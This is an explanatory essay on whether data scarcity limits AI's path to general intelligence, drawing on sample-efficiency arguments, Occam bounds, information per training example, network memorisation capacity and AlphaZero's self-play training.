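# Data Scarcity and the Limits of Learning from Experience

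## The argument and the ideas behind it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) today uses neural networks, programs that learn skills from examples rather than written instructions. Data scarcity means that too few of these examples exist, or that people can't collect and use enough of them. Some forecasters expect this shortage to keep AI from reaching general intelligence, the ability to do or learn the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Others expect engineers to overcome it by creating examples or building systems that need fewer.

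Donald Hobson's *A Data limited future* (2022) makes the sceptical case briefly and plainly. It imagines a near future in which the methods of the time keep improving with more data and then run low on it. AI in this future can do tasks that many people do every day in a form that can be recorded, and tasks that a machine can attempt blindly a million times before making progress. These include computer games, 30-second clickbait videos and simple handling with robot arms. AI could even learn to make an omelette, given enough robots, eggs and people to clean up after the first attempts. But it could not do AI research. "There just aren't enough examples of humans coming up with breakthroughs," Hobson wrote, and a network that has studied existing code will mostly return existing algorithms, with small changes any competent programmer could make. People would still have the advantage of being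 able to learn from little data. Hobson thought this advantage might last more than a decade, until someone found an algorithm with the same ability.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, and together the weights determine the network's output for any given input. Training usually begins with random weights. A computer feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for every example in the training set. The network's skill comes from these examples and is stored in the weights, without anyone writing it down.

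Systems such as ChatGPT are language models, networks that read and write text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights using a smaller set of examples of a particular task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

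Hobson doubted that reinforcement learning alone would ever produce nontrivial code that runs. Companies now apply it on top of pretraining, and programming has advanced faster than other uses of AI, as Tom Reed observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed attributes this to the enormous written record that programmers left of the work itself. Because programming has such plentiful data, Hobson's missed prediction weakens the argument less than it might seem to.

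Generalisation is success on cases outside the training examples. It can be narrow. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a network that has learned chess but does badly at Go, even though the same learning procedure can master either game from scratch. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Forethought suspects that weak generalisation and weak sample efficiency are closely linked, since both show up as poor performance wherever data are scarce.

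### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the case runs as follows. A bit here is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

1. A skill has rules, and writing those rules out as the weights of a network takes some minimum number of bits, the skill's neural length. (Mathematical, once someone has fixed the skill and the kind of network.)
2. Each example supplies a limited amount of information about the rules, so longer rules need more examples. (Mathematical, for a learner with no head start.)
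3. For some skills, the world holds fewer examples than the rules require. (Empirical.)
4. General intelligence includes skills of that kind. (Empirical, and partly a matter of definition.)
5. Present methods will therefore not reach general intelligence unless someone finds more data or builds a better learner. (The conclusion.)

A learner cannot extract information that its examples do not contain. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, illustrates this with a speaker who has three siblings and reveals that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the third sibling's sex from that. Similarly, if a thousand yes-or-no facts separate the right rule from its rivals, and each example settles at most one of them, no learner can reliably find the rule from fewer than a thousand examples. In *Neural Networks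 Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) proved a companion result for short rules: when a simple program generated the data, the network with the shortest description that fits the examples will, with high probability, generalise.

The mathematics leaves a good deal of room for argument about the learner's head start. A learner may begin with assumptions that already favour the right rule, which researchers call a prior. For instance, one standard design for reading images slides a small window across the picture, so the network never has to learn from examples that a cat two inches to the left is still a cat. The pseudonymous essayist treats such built-in assumptions as knowledge like any other, which had to come from somewhere. That may be right, but the assumptions need not have come from examples of the task in question, and the learner can then need far fewer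 examples of that task than the length of the rules would suggest.

The empirical steps are less well supported than their wording implies. Nobody has measured the neural length of driving or of doing good research, and it is unclear whether one example of a scientific breakthrough should be the finished paper or the two years of failed attempts behind it. The claim that the world holds too few examples therefore depends on two unknown quantities, the number of examples a network needs and the number that exist. The available evidence is indirect and comes from which skills networks have learned and how much data each skill took.

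### An exchange from 2009

The reasoning is older than the current technology. In November 2009, members of SL4, a mailing list about far-future technology, were discussing whether a supercomputer named Jaguar could run a network the size of a human brain. One member, who signed as Luke, proposed recording a million or so neurons for a few hours, preferably where the brain connects with the rest of the body, and then training a network until it gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Matt Mahoney (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, replied that a few hours could not be enough unless they yielded at least 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes) of compressed data. The figure came from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had estimated the capacity of human long-term memory from tests of how well people recall words, pictures, numbers and music. When Mahoney counted the brain's connections instead,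 he got 10¹⁵ bits, a million times as much, and he admitted he could not fully explain the difference.

Luke (2009), in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, objected that many different sets of weights could produce the same behaviour, so the examples need only determine the behaviour, which should take less information than the network's whole capacity. Mahoney replied that his figure already allowed for this. His 10⁹ bits were the number needed to distinguish 2 to the power of 10⁹ brains by what they do, and did not include the surplus connections. But he supposed that someone who wanted *a* brain good enough to pass for human in conversation, rather than a copy of one particular brain, "could get by with less."

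That concession weakens the argument somewhat. A company building an AI does not need to reproduce any particular person, and many of the bits that distinguish one brain from the rest must record the names, tunes and street plans its owner happens to remember. A competent mind could hold different ones. The amount of information a brain stores therefore overstates how much the examples have to supply, though neither man said by how much.

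The size of today's training sets raises a second difficulty, visible only in hindsight. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Even at one bit of useful information per token, that is about ten thousand times Mahoney's minimum, so a shortage of total information can hardly be the obstacle. If the argument works at all, it must concern particular skills for which the training data lacks the relevant information, which is how Hobson framed it.

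### The argument in 2026

*The sample efficiency black hole*, a post of 8 June by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), now titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*, starts with the data models use in practice. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. He thinks companies have mostly broadened and improved the data. He counts reinforcement learning as part of that effort. A company uses computing power to generate attempts, a verifier (a procedure that checks answers) picks out the good ones, and the model learns to predict those much as it learned to predict web text.

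The method works only if the model can already sometimes find a right answer. To get it to that point, companies buy demonstrations from human experts, at least hundreds for each skill by Patel's account. These experts even include specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. In one common training method, the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

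Patel also infers from how quickly rivals catch up that data must be the main driver of progress. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months on one estimate he cites. He reasons that a competitor can collect a model's outputs through its public interface but cannot collect the training tricks that way. His conclusion does not necessarily follow, because researchers also spread those tricks when they publish methods and change employers.

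Patel's central comparison is between a person and a leading model. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold. On his own figures, it is 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens and reaches a million only at two hundred trillion, so his estimate is near the top of the range, though even the low end is an enormous gap.

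He anticipates the obvious protests. To the suggestion that evolution did our pretraining for us, he replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of weights in a large model. To the suggestion that children also take in billions of tokens' worth of sights and sounds, he replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. A further protest is that bigger networks learn more from each example, and that the brain, with 100 trillion connections to perhaps five trillion weights in a leading model, is simply bigger. Here Patel turns to scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. They commonly take this form:

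error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The formula adds a size term, which shrinks as N grows, to a data term, which shrinks as D grows. As N grows without limit, the size term vanishes but the data term doesn't change. With the constants from one well-known fit, Patel finds that an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. That seems right for error in predicting text, but the formula doesn't cover how many examples a vastly larger model would need to learn a new skill afterwards.

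The comparison with people shows how wasteful present training is. It also shows that the length of a skill's rules cannot alone determine how many examples are needed, since people would then need as many as machines do. Either people start with much of the answer in place or they learn more from each example. Hobson acknowledged this in the comments under his post, where he wrote that AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner with unlimited computing power, would become vastly superhuman from Wikipedia alone, and that the nearer limits were probably those of current neural networks. The argument's conclusion therefore applies to present methods and would not hold for a better learner.

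Patel does not conclude that AI will stall commercially. A company pays for the wasteful training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and he points out that the same office tasks come up again and again. He expects more trouble with jobs that regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data. He says the companies plan to handle those jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Hobson, however, thought AI research had too few examples to learn from. Patel leaves the question for a later post.

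### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, following the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity means the model needs more of what it already has, such as programming exercises at a level of difficulty it already practises. A shortage of quality means the examples teach the right skill but show it done poorly or incompletely. For instance, a model may have plenty of mathematics problems with answers but few careful, step-by-step solutions by someone good at them. A shortage of coverage means the skill does not appear in the data at all. Forethought's example is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of anyone building one.

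The counting argument applies best to a shortage of examples. Poor quality has much the same effect as a shortage, because each example provides less information. The argument has little bearing on gaps in coverage, because a rule that no example bears on can't be learned from the data, however short it is.

Reed thinks that most economically interesting tasks are in this last position. People have described these tasks, commented on them and given advice about them at length, but have left almost no record of the steps involved in doing them. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes. (GitHub is the main public store of computer code, and a Series B is a start-up's second major round of funding.) He compares current practice to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks better sample efficiency would not help, because multiplying zero data by any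 factor still gives zero. Reed concedes that his claim about what data the companies hold is partly a guess. Zero is also surely too low for many of his cases, since people do learn something about negotiation from books. Still, more advice will not give a model what it could learn from taking part in negotiations, including ones where the other side walks out.

Those who doubt the argument as a whole have three main replies. The first is that machines can generate data. Logan Zoellner, commenting on Hobson's post, gave the example of self-play, in which a system generates unlimited games by playing against copies of itself. The second is that learning transfers from one task to another. Another commenter on the post suggested that a model trained on all of YouTube might need very few examples of a basic household task. The third is that researchers, or AI systems doing research, can find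 better learning algorithms, since the human brain is evidence that such algorithms exist.

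## Why longer rules need more examples

None of these replies disputes that a learner with no head start needs more examples to learn a longer rule. A short counting argument proves this. It gives a number of examples that is always enough and a smaller number that is too few for any learner. Both numbers depend on the language used to write the rule.

### How many examples are enough

Take a rule to be anything that receives a case and returns an answer, such as a spam filter that reads an email and returns yes or no. Its description length is the number of bits it takes to write the rule in some chosen language. Only 2^k different strings of k binary digits exist, so at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of that length. (If no description is also the beginning of another, the same limit covers all descriptions of k bits or fewer.)

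Suppose a k-bit rule produced the answers. A learner goes through the possible rules from shortest to longest and keeps the first one that agrees with every example. It will never go past k bits, because the true rule would pass. It can fail only by stopping early at an impostor, a rule that passes every example by luck. An impostor that errs on a fraction ε of cases passes one randomly drawn example with probability 1 − ε. It passes n of them with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most 2^k candidates, so the chance that even one impostor gets through is at most 2^k × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to run, and solving for n gives

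n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Researchers call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a slightly sharper version that uses the length of the rule the learner found, which may be shorter than the true rule.

Suppose the learner may be wrong on one case in a hundred (ε = 0.01) and must succeed 99 times in 100 (δ = 0.01). For a 10-bit rule, the formula gives about 1,150 examples. A rule that errs on 1% of cases has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of fitting that many examples, and there are only 1,024 candidates, so the risk that any such rule fits them all is about 1%. A 1,000-bit rule takes about 70,000 examples, and a million-bit rule about 69 million. Cutting the risk of failure from 1% to one in a million adds only about 900 examples, but halving the permitted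 error doubles the number needed.

Considering more rules also requires relatively few extra examples. Yang and colleagues point out that replacing a hand-picked set of candidate rules with one a million times larger adds only 20 bits to the calculation, or about 1,400 examples at the settings above. An engineer who isn't sure what the right rule looks like can therefore include almost any candidate rule, provided the right one still has a short description.

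The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but a particular rule may need far fewer. For example, a spam filter's full rule might include a million-bit list of exceptions that together cover less than one email in a hundred. A learner could ignore the list and still be right 99% of the time. However, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) show in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* that on some problems a learner of this kind does need as many examples as the formula gives, to within a constant factor.

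### How few are too few

Counting the possible answers gives a lower limit on the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose 2^k rules are equally likely to be the true one, and each example's answer carries at most b bits. Then there are at most 2^(bm) possible sets of m answers, and the learner can name only one rule for each set. It therefore can't reliably identify the true rule from fewer than k/b examples. If the answers carry a total of only k − 10 bits, the learner has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

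Finding the exact rule from yes-or-no answers takes at least 1,000 examples if the rule is 1,000 bits long, while 70,000 examples guarantee success. Part of the gap arises because randomly drawn examples become less informative as the learner improves. Once it is right on 98% of cases, most new examples only confirm what it would have predicted. Getting close to the rule can take fewer than 1,000 examples.

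In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, Denker and Wittner (1988) applied this kind of counting to neural networks. They imagined a separate copy of a network for every possible setting of its weights. Training then means showing each example to all the copies and discarding those that get it wrong. On average, a yes-or-no example eliminates at most half of the rules the copies represent, so a network that can represent 2^k rules needs about k examples before only one is left.

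They then considered a network that can represent any rule. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million possible cases, and each rule assigns an answer to every case. After the network has been trained on all but one case, two rules still fit, and they give different answers for the last case. Such a network would therefore have to be trained on every case and could never generalise.

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a broader result, the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners have the same average score on cases they haven't seen. For yes-or-no questions that score is 50%, because exactly half of the rules that fit the examples give the answer yes for any unseen case. A sceptic can cite the theorem in support of the scarcity argument, saying that no learner is good at everything, so success in one field is no reason to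 expect it in the next.

The usual reply is that the theorem gives equal weight to rules nobody ever encounters. Of the roughly 2^1,000,000 rules on 20 inputs, at most 2^1,000 can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer, and almost all the rest are patternless lists of answers. Real data usually have patterns, which is why ordinary compression software can shrink most text files to less than half their size. It could not do this to a typical random file. A learner that favours short descriptions therefore loses very little by neglecting the patternless rules, and the same preference can work well in many fields. This answers the theorem, but it doesn't show that the rules of any given skill are short enough to learn from the examples that exist.

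### What one example carries

The lower limit depends on b, the number of bits in each answer, which varies greatly between kinds of training. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. When only 1% of emails are spam, a label carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Text provides more information, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A new model choosing among about 100,000 tokens has about 16 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and about 11 once it has learned how common each token is. Ord estimates about three bits for most of pretraining. A page of 500 tokens therefore provides at most 8,000 bits to a new model and perhaps 1,500 to one further into training.

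In reinforcement learning, a task that the model simply passes or fails yields at most one bit per attempt. It yields the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the yield as about 0.81 bits per attempt when the model succeeds one time in four, and 0.54 when it succeeds one time in eight. At one success in a thousand, the same formula gives about 0.01 bits, so the model needs almost 90 attempts to get one bit. This is why, as Patel observed, the method works only on a model that already finds the answer some of the time.

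The attempts are also long. Ord notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem and a later version used about 23,000, which is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. At that length, a unit of computing power spent on reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth of the information it would in pretraining.

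The totals are correspondingly small. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, works through a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model to R1, made 5.3 million attempts in training, which supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

Reinforcement learning works very well in practice, though on these numbers it should hardly work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post labeled as speculative, suggests that this is because the one bit from each attempt is entirely about whether the model completed the task. Pretraining supplies many more bits, but most of them concern which word comes next, and few bear on whether the model will complete a particular task. As support, the post cites fine-tuning a model to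 imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which provides many more bits from the same text but usually works less well.

The post accepts the rest of the counting argument. A few relevant bits can adjust a model that is already close to the required skill, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Companies therefore add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on text resembling the work it will later practise. Ord's own explanation is that reinforcement learning trades breadth for depth in the trained tasks, so he expects fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible because both treat the bit count as a limit on how much a model can learn, which doesn't determine how useful the learning is.

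### Short programs and long networks

The argument so far has not specified a language for writing rules, but the choice of language determines which rules count as short. Yang and colleagues show that a rule of length k corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−k). A learner that prefers short descriptions therefore favors some rules before it sees any data, and it gives a rule that is one bit shorter twice the prior probability.

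Computer code is one natural choice of language for writing rules. A rule's program length is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to describe an ideal learner. It gives every k-bit program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 2^(−k), then predicts by weighted vote. If a k-bit program generates the data, the learner's total prediction error stays below a fixed multiple of k, however long the data continue. No computer can run Solomonoff's method in full, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish. AIXI, the ideal learner Hobson mentioned, combines this predictor with a method for choosing actions.

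Switching from one programming language to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages. Switching from programs to neural networks can increase description length by much more. Pinon and colleagues compared programs with circuits, which are fixed diagrams of AND, OR and NOT gates. They chose circuits because a simple neural network with finite-precision weights has the same description length as a circuit, up to a constant factor.

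The clearest example is parity, deciding whether a string of n 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A program of a few lines can do this for any n by reading along the string and flipping a yes-or-no value at each 1. A circuit has to connect to every input, so it grows with n. If there are too few examples, the shortest circuit that fits them leaves some input out. Changing that input always changes the right answer but never the circuit's output, so the circuit is right exactly half the time. The learner that writes programs needs a fixed number of examples, while the learner that builds circuits needs a number that grows almost in proportion to n.

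For some functions the gap grows exponentially with n, but Pinon and colleagues had to construct these functions artificially, and they are very hard to compute. Among programs that run in reasonable time, nobody knows whether the gap can grow faster than linearly with n. A proof that it can't would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science. A program is never much longer than a circuit for the same rule, because it can contain the circuit and a short interpreter for it.

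It is less clear how much of this applies to today's AI. The networks in the proof have a separate weight for every connection, while a language model applies the same weights at each position in a text. A network that reads one digit at a time and reuses its weights can compute parity with only a few weights. Pinon and colleagues left such designs for later work. They also ignored the time needed to find the shortest program, which is the main reason engineers train networks instead.

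Even when a network can represent the short rule, ordinary training may not settle on it. Abudy, Well and colleagues tested this on six artificial languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). One language consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they started with a small network that predicts the strings perfectly and let an evolutionary search modify it. The starting network for the a's and b's takes 139 bits to write down.

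When the search penalised description length, it kept the 139-bit solution. The two standard penalties, which discourage large weights, led it to networks of 460 and 600 bits. These fitted the training strings slightly better but the test strings 0.2% and 11.4% worse. On a toy version of English, the length penalty cut a hand-built network from 870 bits to 414 and left it 2% short of the best possible test score. The other methods were 13% to 39% short. On three of the languages, Abudy and colleagues also tried ordinary training, which adjusts the weights step by step, and it too moved away from the perfect solution.

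The networks in these experiments are tiny, and every search began at the right answer. The results therefore show that standard training has no strong preference for the short rule, but not whether penalizing length would help find it. The step-by-step method can't use such a penalty directly, because description length changes in jumps. Researchers have since tried related methods on ARC puzzles, which each come with only a few examples.

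### How many bits a network holds

A network's file size is a poor guide to its neural length because many settings of its weights are equivalent, as Luke pointed out in 2009. Denker and Wittner had already estimated how many. Renumbering the units in a layer, or reversing the sign of a unit and its connections, does not change what the network does. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has about 2^9,500 equivalent settings, but accounting for them saves only about 9,500 bits in a layer that may contain a million weights.

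Storing weights too precisely wastes more bits. Denker and Wittner reasoned that the number of useful bits in a weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections entering the unit. For a thousand connections, this suggests that about ten bits are useful and that finer changes to the weight make no difference. The number of bits needed also depends on how the weights are written. Abudy and colleagues wrote them as fractions, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000.

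A more direct approach is to fill a network with information and see how much it keeps. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which have no pattern and so can be predicted only by memorising them. They measured how much a model had memorised by how many bits it saved when used to compress the strings. As they added strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (more commonly called a parameter). Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight hold no retrievable information.

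Other experiments give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about two bits per parameter, based on made-up biographical facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. Training time also matters. In the biographical experiments, the figure fell from two bits to one when the model saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

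Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether any fixed number of bits per parameter is right in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its width is the number of values it uses to represent each token. After an extensive search for the best training settings, the researchers found the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts perfectly. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only with the logarithm of that number. On its face, this means a slightly larger network could remember vastly more.

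But Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately. This table stores a list of trained numbers for every token, and because the number of tokens in their experiments grew along with the number of facts, the table grew slightly faster than the number of facts did. Since no network can store more bits than its weights contain, most of the information must have ended up in the table. We learn a good deal from their result about where a transformer stores its facts, but much less about whether it can store them in fewer bits overall.

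At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues note that developers trained one such model on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, or roughly 2,000 times that capacity. The model can't have memorised its training text and must have replaced most of it with general patterns. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models memorised until they were full and only then began to generalise.

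All these figures measure capacity, which is an upper limit on the total information a network stores. No one has found a way to measure how much of that information a single skill uses. If a whole model can store at most 3.6 gigabytes, its rule for long division could take a few hundred bits or a billion.

### More weights than examples

The Occam bound gives an impractically large number of examples if one enters the full size of a modern network. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 7.6 billion weights of 16 bits each, so the formula gives about eight trillion examples for 1% error. Yet engineers regularly improve such models with a few thousand problems, and the improvement carries over to problems the model hasn't seen.

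The bound grows with the length of the rule, however, and a huge network can represent a short rule. If one in every 2^k settings of the weights produces a certain rule, then k bits are enough to specify it, no matter how many weights there are. A network with many spare weights has many ways of representing a simple rule, so the rule's effective length can be small. This would explain why large networks generalise if training tends to find rules that many settings produce, but whether it does is unsettled. The theorem by Chatterjee and Sudijono covers a learner that picks the shortest network, and in the experiments by Abudy and colleagues, ordinary training moved away from such a network.

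A second reason, with better experimental support, is that a pretrained model doesn't have to learn the whole rule. The relevant measure is the conditional description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule for someone who already has the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They left Qwen's original weights unchanged and trained only 13 added numbers, using fixed random matrices to spread their effect through the network. The training was reinforcement learning on 7,500 school-level mathematics problems. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and with them the model answered 91% of new problems correctly.

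The size of this improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores for the untouched model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the main results table, which lists 76.0% for a smaller version. The gain may therefore be 15 percentage points or only three. A second experiment, with harder problems, is more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the untouched model scored 40.3%, and adjusting all 7.6 billion weights raised the score to 55.2%. Adjusting just 13 numbers raised it to 50.1%, about two-thirds of that gain.

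With so short a change, the theory has something useful to say. A standard form of the Occam bound for rules that make some mistakes limits the gap between accuracy on the training problems and accuracy on new ones to

√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With k = 208, n = 7,500 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most ten percentage points. With the full 7.6 billion weights, the formula gives a number above 2,000, which is useless because accuracy can't differ by more than 100 points. The ten-point limit is valid only if Qwen's pretraining data did not include the problems, and the paper mentions evidence that it may have included similar ones.

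The same experiments bear on the puzzle about reinforcement learning. When Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions using only the 13 numbers, it scored only 83%. They suggest that imitation makes a model store the irrelevant details of each solution along with the useful part, and that 208 bits are too few to hold both.

Transfer between tasks reduces the number of examples needed, because learning one task shortens the description of the next. The learner acquires the shared bits once, in pretraining or, for humans, partly through the genome, and can use them for every later task. For the scarcity argument, the relevant length is therefore the length of what the pretrained model still lacks. For school mathematics this was a few hundred bits, because Qwen could already solve most of the problems. It could be much longer for a skill that has left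 little trace in the training text.

### When new cases differ from the examples

The Occam bound also assumes that the learner's later cases come from the same source as its examples, in the same proportions. If they don't, a preference for short rules can do harm. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the right rule accepts any run of zeros followed by an equal run of ones. If the training examples include every string of up to four digits, the rule accepts only 01 and 0011, and a rule that lists these two strings may be shorter than one that counts. If so, a learner that prefers short rules will choose the list, classify every training example correctly and then wrongly reject 000111.

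They then trained small language models to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model could read the full written record of the calculation. The other, which they call recursive, could read only the sub-problem it was working on. Both were right at least 99.6% of the time on calculations of the lengths used in training. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the full-record model scored 24.5%. At two and a half to three times the training length, the scores were 95.7% and 6.2%.

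To find out what the failing model had learned, the researchers planted a shortcut by making a value from deep inside the calculation match the final answer throughout training. When they broke the match, the accuracy of the model that could see the whole record fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it answered with the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy was 87.3%.

A larger training set of the same kind would not have helped, because a rule that copies the planted value gives the right answer on every example in it. For a learner that keeps the shortest rule consistent with its data, one example in which the planted value and the answer differ would be enough to rule out copying. Forethought distinguished this kind of gap in coverage from a shortage of examples. Hiding the rest of the record also worked, but only because Yang and colleagues had designed the task and knew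 in advance which parts of the record mattered.

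## Board games and video games: practice without limit

A programmer who has the exact rules of a game can fill any gap in the data, because a computer can play on from any position and see who wins. In 2017, a chess program trained this way beat a world-champion program without studying any human games.

### Short rules, long judgement

The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes of code, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Playing well requires a different rule, which takes a position and returns a good move. A short program could do this in principle, using a procedure called minimax. It follows every line of play to its end, assumes that each side picks its best move, and works backwards to the best move now. It would play perfectly, but in practice it would never finish, because chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

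Nobody knows how to write a short rule that judges positions well and runs in a reasonable time. Chess programmers got part of the way by hand. They gave each piece a value, added terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety, and let the computer search millions of positions a second. *Learning to Play* reports that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, and programs had to learn from recorded games and later from their own. The network that judges positions for AlphaZero, the 2017 program, has tens of millions of weights. Its file size overstates the neural length of good chess, but that length is still far greater than a few hundred bytes.

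### How AlphaZero trained

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They trained a separate copy for each of three games: chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They supplied the rules, a network structured to match the board's grid, and a few settings such as the maximum length of a game. The network receives a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. Its weights started random, and training repeated four steps.

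1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
2. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move, then picks a move at random in proportion to the counts. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules settle the result.
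3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's first guess at each move comes closer to the search's counts, and its predicted result comes closer to the real one.
4. The updated network plays the next games.

In symbols, step 3 reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of simulations that tried it and p is the probability the network gave it. The last term penalizes large weights.

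Looking ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from the search it guides. The improved network then helps the search find even better moves, which can be used to train the network again. Training also uses the results of the games, which are determined by the rules, to correct the network's wrong predictions.

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. Shogi took 24 million games and Go 21 million. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours, or roughly 19 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero had discovered the twelve openings people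 play most often by itself.

A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results of 44 million games supply at most about nine megabytes. The search counts supply much more, because they give a full set of probabilities for every move. But the search used only the rules and the network, so it added no facts from outside.

### Where the skill came from

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to rule this out. Let W be something in the world, X the data someone has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X without looking at W again. Then

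I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W) is the average number of bits that X reveals about W. In the earlier example of the three siblings, no reworking of the facts about the first two could reveal the sex of the third.

A similar limit applies when information is measured by program length. The shortest description of a program's output can't be much longer than the program and its input together. AlphaZero's final weights are the output of a short training program that starts from the rules, so by this measure they contain almost no information beyond the rules.

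Finzi and colleagues accept both theorems and trace the puzzle to their assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Someone with that much power would learn nothing from AlphaZero, because they could already have worked out perfect chess from the rules. Everyone else can learn from AlphaZero what would take thousands of hours of computing to work out from the rules.

They therefore propose a measure that depends on the learner's computing power. Fix a limit on running time. Among the programs that can predict the data within that limit, find the one that minimises

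length of the program + bits still needed to record the data, given its predictions

The first part, called epiplexity, is the structure that a learner with a given amount of computing power can extract. The second part is whatever still looks random to that learner. By this measure, a computation can produce more structure than went into it.

Generating more data doesn't always give a learner more to learn. Finzi and colleagues tested this on a row of 64 cells, each on or off, where a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could find no pattern in the output. With rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training and learned a great deal of structure. All three rules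 are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Generating data therefore helps with a shortage only when the output has patterns the learner can find, as it evidently does in chess and Go.

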